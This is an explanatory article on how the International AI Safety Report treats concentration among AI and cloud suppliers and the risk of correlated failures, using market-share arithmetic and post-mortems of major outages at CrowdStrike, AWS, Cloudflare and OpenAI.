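# Market concentration and single points of failure in the International AI Safety Report

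## The reports and the argument they make about shared AI suppliers

The *International AI Safety Report* is a series of reviews of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It began with the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries attending agreed to support a "State of the Science" report. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Under terms that the UK government set out in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) and that still hold, the report must summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and must make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

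The report has had three editions. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, had 75 contributing experts and came out in May 2024 for the AI summit in Seoul. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, had 96 and came out in January 2025 ahead of the summit in Paris. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and had more than 100. It focuses more narrowly on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no section on market concentration. It is intended to complement broader assessments, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

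Researchers at universities and independent institutes write most of each report. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations reviews the drafts, and civil society groups and companies also comment. The company reviewers for the January 2025 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which develop or host the kind of model the reports cover. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the writers kept full discretion over the text, and neither governments nor industry influenced the content.

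The argument about shared suppliers takes up five pages of the January 2025 edition, in section 2.3.3, "Market concentration and single points of failure". The interim edition has a shorter version.

### The terms

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) defines market concentration as "the degree to which a small number of companies control an industry", which reduces competition and gives those companies more control over prices and innovation. It defines a single point of failure as "a part in a larger system whose failure disrupts the entire system", and gives the example of one AI system with a central role in the economy or in critical infrastructure.

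Market concentration is a property of an industry, and a single point of failure is a property of how a system is built, so either can exist without the other. A hospital that runs all its records through one small software company has a single point of failure even if fifty such companies compete for its business. Three companies could sell every AI model in the world without creating a single point of failure if every customer had contracts with two of them and could switch in a minute.

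The definition of a single point of failure also excludes most of the scenarios in the reports, which instead involve a common cause, meaning one event or defect that makes several otherwise separate systems fail. If a faulty model stopped work at one bank in three, for example, it would be a common cause but not a single point of failure for banking, because banking would continue. The result would be correlated failure, which means that separate organisations fail together more often than chance would produce.

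Organisations can share an AI supplier at more than one level. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers design for others to adapt to many tasks. The glossary of the January 2025 edition defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, to make an application. Many software companies do not run a model themselves. Their products use an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the supplier's computers, which the supplier may rent from a cloud provider. Products that look nothing alike can therefore share a model, an API, a cloud provider, or all three.

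"Systemic risk" has at least three meanings in this field. The International AI Safety Report uses it for broad societal risks from developing and deploying general-purpose AI, beyond those from the capabilities of individual models, including job losses and environmental damage. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. In finance, it means a risk to the financial system as a whole.

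### The chain of argument

The writers do not number their steps, but the argument of section 2.3.3 has five.

1. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies that already lead enjoy advantages that newcomers lack. Few developers remain.
2. Organisations in finance, health care, cybersecurity and other critical sectors adopt AI, and the models of those few developers become the backbone of many of their applications.
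3. A flaw, bug, vulnerability or bias in one widely used model therefore reaches many organisations, and could make them fail at the same time.
4. The sectors depend on one another, so a failure in one can do harm in the next.
5. No established method exists for modelling how far such a failure would spread, which makes it hard to design safeguards against it.

The January 2025 edition gives an example of how reliance on a shared model could lead to simultaneous failures, in which a security flaw in a dominant model exposes banks, government agencies and other critical systems to coordinated attack. The interim edition had given two other examples. In one, attackers flood a widely used AI API with requests until it stops responding, and public infrastructure that relies on it stops working too. In the other, several banks rely on the same model and so make similar choices at the same time,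 which could destabilise markets.

The first two steps describe an industry and its customers, and the reports state them mostly as present fact. The reports describe simultaneous failure as something that "could" happen. The lack of a modelling method limits what anyone knows about the other steps and is not itself part of the causal story. Without a method, nobody can show whether a failure would cascade through society or end within hours.

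When a few developers supply widely used AI systems, a fault in a shared component is enough to cause many failures at once, even if the affected sectors don't depend on one another. That dependence is necessary only for the argument's claim about cascades, in which harm spreads from one sector to another.

### One model under a bank, a hospital and an electricity company

Suppose a bank uses an AI product to sort fraud alerts, a hospital uses one to draft discharge summaries, and an electricity company uses one to turn fault reports into job sheets for repair crews. Each bought its product from a different software company, but all three products send their requests to the same model.

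For that to happen, three software companies had to choose the same model separately, which is more likely when there are fewer popular models. If each company picks at random among three equally popular models, the chance that all three pick the same one is 1 in 9, and the chance that at least two do is 7 in 9. With ten equally popular models, those chances are 1 in 100 and 28 in 100. The bank, the hospital and the electricity company may never learn that they depend on the same model, since no two of their contracts name the same company.

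Next, each organisation has to need its product, which is a much stronger condition than having one. If the drafting tool stops, doctors can still type the discharge summaries themselves, though more slowly. The bank is in a worse position if it has cut the team that used to sort fraud alerts by hand, because the alerts keep arriving. Adoption figures count both cases the same way. The argument holds only if organisations rely on the product during the hours or days a repair takes and have no fallback, such as a second model, a manual procedure, or staff who remember that procedure.

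Then something has to go wrong in the part they share. An API outage easily meets this condition because it stops every request. A flaw in the model affects only the users whose requests trigger it. Suppose the model garbles drug doses when they appear in a table. The hospital has a serious problem, but the bank and the electricity company are unaffected because they never send it drug doses. A fault in the content filter that one software company added around the model affects only that company's customers. An attacker who finds a way to manipulate the model still has to reach it through each product separately, and some products may block more than others. Bias, which the International AI Safety Report lists alongside bugs and vulnerabilities, could tilt decisions at all three organizations for years without any of them failing on a particular day.

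Finally, the harm can spread only if the hospital depends on the electricity company for something that the AI failure has interrupted. Hospitals depend on electricity, but the product in the example writes job sheets, so its failure would delay repairs rather than cut the power. It would affect the hospital only if a line came down during the outage, the delay in sending a crew outlasted the hospital's own generators, and nobody at the electricity company arranged the repair by phone. If the company had instead let the model control the flow of power on its network, a failure could affect the hospital far more directly. Critical sectors do depend on one another, but that general fact does not establish which of these situations holds.

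### What concentration changes

Suppose that every supplier's model is down on one day in 100, independently of the others. Concentration then makes customers more likely to lose service at the same time, but it does not change how often each one loses it. The bank is without service on one day in 100 whether it shares a supplier with the whole country or with nobody. The bank and the hospital are both without service on one day in 10,000 if they use different suppliers, and on one day in 100 if they use the same one.

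How likely are they to share? If customers choose suppliers independently and in proportion to market share, the chance that any two of them have the same one is the sum of the squared market shares,

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the first supplier's share of the market, s₂ the next one's, and so on. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it as a standard measure of concentration. With p for the chance that a given supplier is down on a given day, the chance that both customers are down is

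Hp + (1 − H)p²

With three equal suppliers, H is one third, and the bank and the hospital lose service together on about 34 days in 10,000. That is 34 times as often as they would if they were certain to use different suppliers. With ten equal suppliers, they lose service together about 11 times as often as they would in that case.

Under these assumptions, concentration does not change the total number of failures but bunches them together. The assumptions understate the bunching when suppliers rent computers from the same cloud provider, because those suppliers do not fail independently. They could also overstate the total number of failures, because a large supplier may well be more reliable than the small ones it displaced. In that case, every customer has fewer failures than before, but a larger share of the remaining failures affects all customers at once.

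Two failures on the same day do more harm than two failures a month apart if a hospital needs the bank or electricity company that has also failed, if all the victims are waiting for the same engineers, or if each organisation's emergency plan was to rely on a neighbour that is now in the same trouble. The argument therefore depends on the interdependence of sectors, or something like it. Without that, a society that shares one supplier suffers about the same total harm as a society that uses several, even though its failures happen together.

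### Power, dependence and correlated failure

Section 2.3.3 groups together three concerns: companies' power over decisions, customers' dependence on a supplier, and correlated failure. All three arise from a concentrated market, but they otherwise have little in common. The following sections cover dependence and correlated failure.

Bengio and his co-authors expect a few companies to dominate decisions about how to develop and deploy general-purpose AI. They add that a single model could influence decisions in many organisations, in ways that might be benign, subtle, inadvertent or deliberately exploited, and that a few companies or governments could use the technology for manipulation, censorship and control. All of this could happen even without a technical failure. A company's influence over what a hospital's software recommends is probably greatest when the software works well and everybody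 trusts it. A second supplier on standby would protect the hospital from an outage but do very little about the influence of whichever supplier it was using. Competition law and democratic oversight can do more than engineering to address the question of who governs these companies.

A customer depends on a supplier when it cannot replace that supplier in the time available. This becomes a problem whenever supply stops, even if nothing has malfunctioned. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports that the US government has asked the AI developer Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. A business whose product could run only on one of these models would have been in the same position as during an outage, except that engineers could not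 have said when service would return. Price rises, bankruptcies and the retirement of old models can have similar effects.

Correlated failure, by contrast, requires at least two customers and a common cause. A hospital that depends entirely on a supplier nobody else uses is badly exposed, but its failure won't be correlated with anyone else's. Conversely, banks with different suppliers, each able to switch within the hour, could still all approve the same bad loans if the models had learned from similar data and made the same mistake. Switching would not help them, and neither would having more companies in the market, unless the new companies' models made different mistakes. A decision like the US government's can also be a common cause, since it reaches every affected customer on the same day. The common cause doesn't have to be a fault. In the interim edition's example of the banks, each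 bank's model may be working exactly as its developer intended, and the trouble comes from how many banks are following it.

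## Why a few companies supply the models and the computing

In the January 2025 edition, Bengio attributes market concentration to entry costs, economies of scale, and user data that improves later models. A leading AI model costs a great deal to build before it has any customers. Established companies can spread that cost over many more customers than a newcomer can, and they may be training their next models on what those customers typed. The evidence for entry costs is much better than the evidence for user data, and the three causes have different implications for how many companies survive.

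### Entry costs

Developers of large models pay for computing, staff and data. Most of the computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. According to Bengio, a top-tier GPU such as Nvidia's H100 cost $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, and developers typically use thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Ten thousand would cost $200 million to $300 million, not counting the building, networking or electricity.

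The same edition reproduces estimates of training costs from the 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University. The Transformer, the 2017 design that most of today's language models follow, cost about $930 to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.3 million and its GPT-4 cost $78.4 million. The highest estimate, $191.4 million, is for Google's Gemini Ultra of 2023. These sums cover only computing, not staff, data or failed experiments. The cost of training the most advanced models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and the edition forecast that it could exceed $1 billion by 2027. Growth would not have to speed up for that to happen, since at those rates a cost of $191.4 million passes $1 billion in one and a half to two and a half years.

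The chart also includes Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model that cost an estimated $3.9 million to train, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4 and a fiftieth of the one for Gemini Ultra. Llama 2 was weaker than either, but plenty of work does not need the strongest model. High training costs therefore limit how many companies can compete to build the most capable models, but they are a poor guide to how many can supply a tool that drafts discharge summaries.

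Bengio's interim edition notes that 70% of people who earn AI doctorates at North American universities now take jobs in private industry, up from 21% two decades ago. In 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities produced three. These figures show that companies have overtaken universities, but not that the work is concentrated in a few companies, since industry also includes small start-ups. Established technology companies also have an advantage in data, because they already own search engines, social networks and other services that generate it, while a newcomer has to collect, buy, label and clean its own.

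A newcomer can get access to chips in three ways, according to *The real winners of the AI Race* by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches and campaigns on multinational corporations. It can buy them and build a cluster, use a public supercomputer, or rent time in a cloud provider's data centres. Most of the start-ups that SOMO analysed rent, most often from Amazon, Oracle, Google or Microsoft. Renting replaces a huge upfront payment with ongoing payments, which makes it easier to enter the market. It also makes the newcomer a customer of companies that sell AI models themselves, and it puts one more model in the same few networks of data centres.

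### Economies of scale

Let F be the fixed cost of developing a model, N the number of users, and c the cost of serving one user for a year. The average cost per user is then

F/N + c

If F is the $191.4 million estimate for Gemini Ultra, the first term is $191.40 for a company with one million users and $1.91 for a company with 100 million. If the larger company charges just enough to cover its costs and the smaller one matches that price, the smaller one loses about $189 per user each year.

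How far this advantage extends depends on c. The cost per query is small, as Bengio says, but the queries add up. The interim edition cites an estimate that OpenAI's systems cost $700,000 a day to run in April 2023. That comes to about $256 million a year, more than the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra. If 100 million people were using those systems, c was about $2.56 a year. The two estimates are for different companies, so the table below shows the shape of the curve rather than any company's actual costs.

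| Users | Fixed cost per user (F/N) | Average cost per user (F/N + c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $191.40 | $193.96 |
| 10 million | $19.14 | $21.70 |
| 100 million | $1.91 | $4.47 |
| 1 billion | $0.19 | $2.75 |

A company that grows from one million users to 100 million cuts its average cost per user by $189. Growing from 100 million to one billion saves only another $1.72 per user. Economies of scale like these shut out small companies but leave room for several large ones, since a company with a few hundred million users is at no great disadvantage to one with a billion.

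The training cost, F, does not stay constant. If each new generation costs two or three times as much to train as the last, a company needs two or three times as many users, or that much more revenue from each, to keep training costs at the same share of revenue. It also has less time to recover the money when a rival releases a better model within months. Google can pay for several generations from its advertising income. A start-up has to persuade investors to fund each one, which is one reason the number of companies at the frontier could shrink even as the number of customers grows.

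The reports also count model size among the economies of scale. Larger models tend to perform better, better models attract more customers, and the added demand justifies training a still larger model. This loop favors any company that can afford to train the next, larger model, however many customers it has now. It also partly offsets the cost advantage, because a larger model does more calculations for each answer, which raises c.

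### Data from users

The argument from user data is that people's conversations with a model become training data, which the developer uses to improve the next model, and the improvement attracts more users. Bengio calls this a network effect, the economists' term for a product becoming more valuable as more people use it. A telephone becomes more useful as soon as a friend buys one, but any benefit from a language model's new users has to wait until the developer retrains it.

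For that to happen, the developer has to be allowed to train on what its customers send. Banks and hospitals may well forbid this, and they matter most to the argument about critical sectors. The conversations also have to contain something the developer could not get in other ways, such as paying experts to write examples or generating data with another model. And the benefit must keep growing with the number of users. If the developer can already find most of a model's common mistakes in ten million people's conversations, those of the next hundred million add little.

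At this point, the January 2025 edition cites *Lifelong Pretraining* (2022) by Jin and colleagues and *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) by Gupta and colleagues. Both are about how to keep training an existing model as new text becomes available. They support the claim that developers can keep adding data to a model, but they don't address whether the developer with the most users ends up with the best model, which is the question concentration depends on.

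### How customers divide among the models

Section 2.3.3 claims that market shares for general-purpose AI tend to be highly concentrated, but it gives shares only for cloud computing, not for the models themselves. It also gives training costs, which indicate how few companies could build a leading model but not how customers are divided among those companies. That division determines how likely two customers are to share a supplier and be exposed to the same failure. If one of three developers has 90% of the market and the others have 5% each, two customers chosen at random have about an 82% chance of sharing a supplier, compared with one in three if the shares are equal.

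Share of the model market can also be measured in several ways. Counting users gives most weight to chatbots for the general public. Counting revenue favours expensive models, and counting requests favours cheap ones that software calls automatically. The useful measure for correlated failure would be the share of banks, hospitals or utilities whose important products depend on each model. A developer could lead the consumer market but have few hospital customers, or the reverse. Indirect purchases make this dependence harder to count, because a hospital that uses a model through a software company's product may not be recorded as a customer of the model's developer.

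### How concentrated the cloud market is

Cloud computing is easier to measure because analysts have tracked it for years. Bengio puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67%, based on a chart that shows them with 31%, 25% and 11% in the first quarter of 2024. Synergy Research Group's *Huge Cloud Market Sees a Strong Bounce in Growth Rate* (2024) reports the same shares. Synergy, a market research firm, measures business spending on cloud infrastructure, which covers rented computing, platforms for building software, and private clouds hosted for one customer. In the public cloud alone, where many customers share a provider's machines, it put the three companies' combined share at 72%.

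Competition authorities usually calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index from percentages, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The contribution of the three companies is

31² + 25² + 11² = 961 + 625 + 121 = 1,707

The next five companies on the chart have 2% to 4% each and add 37 points. If none of the others has more than 2%, they add at most 40, so the total is no more than 1,784. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so on these figures the cloud market was just below that threshold.

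A narrower market definition changes that result. Gartner (2025), another market research firm, looked only at infrastructure as a service, the rental of basic computing, storage and networks. In 2024 Amazon had 37.7% of that market and Microsoft 23.9%, and those two shares alone put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at about 1,990 or higher. The top five companies together had 82.1%. World Commerce Review's *Big techs' AI empire*, which draws on work by the economists Gambacorta and Shreeti, gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google nearly 75% of the same market and calls it the segment most relevant to AI. If that is right, "highly concentrated" is a fair description of the computing on which AI runs, although the 67% figure alone does not quite establish this.

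The 67% is also hard to compare with figures for other dates. Synergy Research Group has changed how it treats revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to a footnote in its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*. The firm's later series, in *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), gives the three companies 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in the third quarter of 2025. Early 2024 falls between the first two dates, so the newer method would probably have produced 61% or 62% for that period. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy figures that add up to 61% for the third quarter of 2026.

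| Period | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 (older method) | 31% | 25% | 11% | 1,707 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |

The consistent series shows that the big three's combined share has hardly moved in three years, so the difference between the 67% and the 61% doesn't mean they are losing their hold. Google has gained share and Amazon has lost some, and the index falls because the three are now closer in size. Haranas reports that spending in the market reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year and double the level eight quarters earlier. The three companies' 61% share of that is about $102 billion, so businesses depend on them for far more computing than they did when the reports appeared.

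Adding the other companies that Haranas lists brings the index for the whole market to a little under 1,370. So two customers who each choose a cloud provider at random, in proportion to market share, would choose the same one about one time in seven. At the failure rate from the earlier example, they would lose service together on about 14 days in 10,000, less than half as often as with three equal suppliers.

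Those shares are worldwide, but banks and hospitals in any one country choose from a shorter list. Seven of the listed companies are Chinese and together account for about 10% of spending, and few hospitals in Europe or North America are likely to use them. Without those seven, the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rises to about 68%, and their contribution to the index rises to about 1,600. Shares of spending also give large customers more weight than small ones, so the true figure for hospitals or small banks could be much higher or lower.

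### The layers beneath the models

Cloud providers, whose large data centres usually supply computing to developers and users of AI, themselves depend on suppliers of advanced chips, networking equipment and energy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes this chain in its November 2025 work on competition in AI infrastructure. When a few companies dominate the early stages of the chain, everything built on their products depends on them. A hundred competing applications may use only ten models, three cloud providers and one chip design.

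The International AI Safety Report notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is the main supplier to designers of AI chips such as Nvidia. US technology companies have been the main buyers of Nvidia's H100. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft have also announced their own chips, which could weaken Nvidia's position and spread the supply more widely. But the companies that would gain most already own much of the rest of the supply chain, and they would still need a manufacturer for the chips they design.

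A halt in chip production would disrupt AI services more slowly than a cloud failure. If TSMC stopped production tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the shortage would affect developers and cloud providers over the following months. Customers of a cloud provider lose service within the hour when its network fails. The only chip problem that would spread as quickly is a hidden defect in a widely used chip, which would also affect many developers and cloud providers at once.

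The layers also have common owners and partners. The article in World Commerce Review divides the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications, and finds the largest technology companies active in all five. Those that do not own a leading developer may partner with one. Staff of the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, studied three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

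Counting only the developers can make the market look more diverse than it is. Suppose three developers each have a third of the market, and two of them run their models on the same cloud while the third uses another. Two customers picked at random have the same developer one time in three, but they depend on the same cloud five times in nine, because one cloud carries two thirds of the market and the other carries one third. Customers are less likely to lose service if their developer runs its service on two clouds and can move traffic between them when one fails. Using the second cloud only to train new models doesn't protect customers during an outage.

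Some developers are now becoming infrastructure companies. Haranas reports that Anthropic and SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI earlier in 2026, entered Synergy's top ten cloud companies for the first time in the third quarter, with 2% and 3% of spending on cloud infrastructure. CoreWeave, one of the newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, also has 2%. These figures cannot replace the missing data on shares of the model market. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge or be bought.

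### Close rivals and falling prices

The market for models looks much more competitive to customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models at or near the top, and the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November 2026 on an index of standard tests kept by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight models are some months behind. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $13 today would cost $1 next year.

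This evidence counts against the strongest version of the user-data argument. OpenAI had a long head start in users with ChatGPT, and if conversations with users gave the leader a decisive advantage, Anthropic should have found it very hard to catch up. User data may still help every developer that has a lot of it, but it has not yet let one of them move far ahead of the others. The Bengio edition contains a warning about entry costs, in a note its chair added after the writing had finished. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, which he took as a sign that researchers were succeeding in making advanced models cheaper to use.

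The market can stay concentrated even as prices fall. Epoch AI's estimate tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, while the cost of training the best model has been rising. More companies can therefore supply what was the best performance a year ago, but only a few can pay to train the best model now. How many suppliers a customer can choose from depends on how capable a model it needs. A product that sorts routine fault reports could probably switch among a dozen suppliers, but one that finds weaknesses in a bank's software may have only three, because attackers may be using the strongest models.

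Fierce price competition can even reduce the number of companies. Suppose a market has M users, each paying a price p a year, and n equal companies that each spend F to develop a model. A company covers its costs only if its share of the margin is at least F, so the market can support no more than

n = M(p − c)/F

With a billion users, a margin of $2 a year on each, and F at $191.4 million, there is room for ten companies. There is room for only two if competition cuts the margin to 50 cents, or if the margin stays at $2 and F rises to $1 billion. The model leaves out a lot, including investors who will fund losses for years and businesses that pay thousands of dollars where a consumer pays nothing. But it explains how prices can fall for customers in a market that few newcomers can afford to enter. Newcomers that succeed tend to attract offers from the companies they were competing with.

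Price competition can concentrate customers on one supplier even when no company leaves the market. Suppose ten developers have equally good models and equal market shares, so that two customers chosen at random have a one in ten chance of using the same developer. One developer halves its price, and within a few months most software companies have moved to it. There are still ten developers, and every customer is better off, but a fault in that one model now affects most of the market. Low prices can also reduce this risk by making it affordable to keep a second model ready, though whether a customer does so depends less on the model's price than on the work of testing a product with both models.

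Open-weight models also change the calculation. Whoever trained the model has already paid F, so a company that wants to sell access to a copy needs only computers and staff. Many small companies can therefore compete to run models even if very few can train them. A hospital can then keep its service when the original developer has an outage, withdraws the model or goes bankrupt. But all the copies have the same flaws, and if the companies that run them rent their computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, they can also fail at the same time.

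## How an outage at one supplier stops many services at once

Bengio's interim edition describes a flood of requests to an AI API, which is a denial-of-service attack. The attackers would not need to break into anything, find a flaw in the model, or even know who its customers are. AI services are harder to defend than ordinary websites in one respect, because a request that costs almost nothing to send can keep an expensive chip busy for several seconds. Suppliers protect themselves by limiting how many requests each customer can send and filtering out traffic that looks hostile.

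Customers lose service whether an attacker or an engineer causes the outage. Some of the best-documented large outages since July 2024, at CrowdStrike, Amazon, Cloudflare and OpenAI, began with a software bug, a faulty update or a maintenance error, and three of the four involved security software.

### The path of a request

When a doctor uses the drafting tool from the earlier example to request a discharge summary, the request passes through several companies' computers before it reaches a model. Some of these computers sit in a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that a cloud provider runs together. The path varies between products but typically has seven stages.

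| Stage | What it does | What stops if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's computers and network | Send the request | All computer work at that hospital |
| The software company's application | Adds the patient's notes and instructions for the model | The product, at every hospital that uses it |
| Address lookup (DNS) | Turns the API's name into the numeric address of a server | New connections to that name, even if the servers are healthy |
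| A protective network, such as Cloudflare's | Filters out hostile traffic and passes on the rest | Websites and APIs behind it |
| The API's gateway | Checks the customer's credentials and picks a server | Every product that uses the API |
| The model service | Runs copies of the model on GPUs | Products that use that model |
| The cloud region | Supplies computers, databases and network connections | Everything in the region that has no copy elsewhere |

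The request needs all seven stages to work at once. If each stage works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the whole path works 0.999⁷, or about 99.3%, of the time. The path is therefore down for about 61 hours a year, although each stage is down for less than nine hours.

Three outages at OpenAI in July 2026 began at different points on this path. On 14 July, according to OpenAI (2026), a change to its web routing sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, and some people could not load the ChatGPT website or sign in for about 40 minutes. OpenAI reported no trouble with the API, so a hospital product that used it probably kept working. On 25 July, an incompatible configuration update broke an internal service that supports sign-ins, which is further along the path. OpenAI reported errors in the API as well as in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The errors lasted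 51 minutes and, after a break of an hour and a half, another 34 minutes.

The longest of the three outages, on 23 July, began at a supplier of OpenAI's infrastructure. During routine network maintenance, the supplier's maintenance system extended the job to extra devices and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of a region. OpenAI's engineers began to move traffic elsewhere about an hour after the first errors. The supplier restored the region's connection within four hours, but its automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks then came on in other regions and dropped traffic there. OpenAI reports that full recovery took six hours and 42 minutes. Much of the scenario in the interim edition happened in this outage without an attacker.

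All three were failures of AI services, but no model malfunctioned in any of them. OpenAI disclosed only that "some users" had errors on 23 July, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of those users were hospitals or banks.

### Twenty hospitals with the same average

Suppose that each of twenty hospitals uses an AI system that is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the systems fail independently, the chance that exactly k of them are down at a given moment is

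C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k hospitals out of twenty. Adding up the results for five or more hospitals gives about 1.4 in a million, which is 43 seconds a year. If the hospitals all share one system, all twenty are down together 1% of the time, and the 43 seconds become 88 hours.

Sharing a supplier does not change a hospital's average downtime. A regulator who asked all twenty hospitals for their downtime would hear 88 hours from each, whether or not they shared a supplier. To see the risk of simultaneous outages, the regulator would have to ask when each outage happened and compare the dates.

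Sharing one system also reduces the time during which at least one hospital is down, from 18% with separate systems to 1%. The table shows that a middle course, with four systems serving five hospitals each, has its own drawback.

| Arrangement | Five or more down | Ten or more down | All twenty down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate systems | 43 seconds a year | Practically never | Practically never |
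| Four systems, five hospitals each | 345 hours a year | 5 hours a year | Less than a second a year |
| One shared system | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |

When twenty hospitals use four suppliers instead of one, an outage at five of them becomes about four times as common, but an outage at all twenty becomes very rare. This is an improvement if the other hospitals can cover for the five, but not if losing five is already a disaster, for example because they are the only ones in a city. Market concentration figures don't measure the other hospitals' spare capacity, so they are not enough to tell whether the change is worthwhile.

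Real hospitals share only some parts of the path. Suppose a tenth of each hospital's downtime comes from a shared supplier and the rest from local faults, such as a broken network switch. All twenty are then down together for nearly nine hours a year, about 730 times as long as five or more would be down together if their systems were fully separate. A shared supplier that causes little of each hospital's downtime can therefore account for almost all of the risk of a widespread failure, and a hospital doesn't reduce the risk from that supplier by fixing its local faults.

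### Failures in shared software

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates the database's address record, so that the work would continue if one copy failed. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a new one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that old list. This left the address record empty, so new connections to DynamoDB failed. The automatic system could not repair the record, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

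AWS restored the addresses in two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption went on for another 12 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needed the database for its regular checks, and its claims on many of those servers had expired. When the database came back, the system tried to renew all the expired claims and fell so far behind that it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later in the morning, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because the network settings of new servers had not yet arrived.

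Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat were among the services disrupted, according to *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors the internet. Callers to businesses that use AWS's call-centre product heard busy tones or silence. Servers that customers had started before the fault kept running, and customers with copies of their database in other regions could use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, some customers of an AWS data-analysis service could not run queries in any region, because a defect made the software check their credentials through Northern Virginia.

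AI had no part in causing the AWS outage. It was slightly more involved in the outage of 18 November 2025, when Cloudflare's network stopped delivering much of its traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions had created duplicate entries in a file that the company sends to all its machines every few minutes. The file lists the traits that a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The software normally handled about 60 traits and had a limit of 200, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Within minutes, a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services that ThousandEyes monitors were returning errors. The fault was in how the software handled the model's input file, and the model is specialised rather than general-purpose AI.

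Some customers still used an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules against bots would therefore have turned away real visitors. A website's owner may take much longer to notice this problem than an error page, because the site can still appear to work.

A fault at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, spread to its customers' own computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes an update to the attack-detection rules in its Falcon software, released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. One new rule needed a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. Tests had missed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds that the rules were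 separate from the AI in Falcon, so the event is evidence about shared software and not about AI.

The update affected only Windows machines that had a recent version of Falcon and were online during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Even so, it caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines. A supplier's share of all computers is a poor measure of the harm it can do, because a hospital's admissions computer counts the same in that share as a home gaming PC.

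Protective software is especially likely to cause failures of this kind because it has to change quickly. Attackers keep changing their tactics, so Cloudflare sends its file out often and CrowdStrike keeps updating its detection rules. Customers could choose to run an older version of the Falcon program, but not of the rules. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which a few machines receive each update first. This limits the damage from a bad update but leaves most customers without the new protection for longer.

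An AI supplier can also change what runs behind an API without asking its customers to install anything. But recovery should be easier than it was with Falcon, because when an API stops, the hospital's computers still work and the supplier can fix the fault in one place.

### Why recovery outlasts the repair

In all four cases, service took much longer to return than the supplier took to remove the original fault.

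| Outage | Original fault removed after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 1 hour 18 minutes | About 99% of machines back by 29 July, ten days later |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
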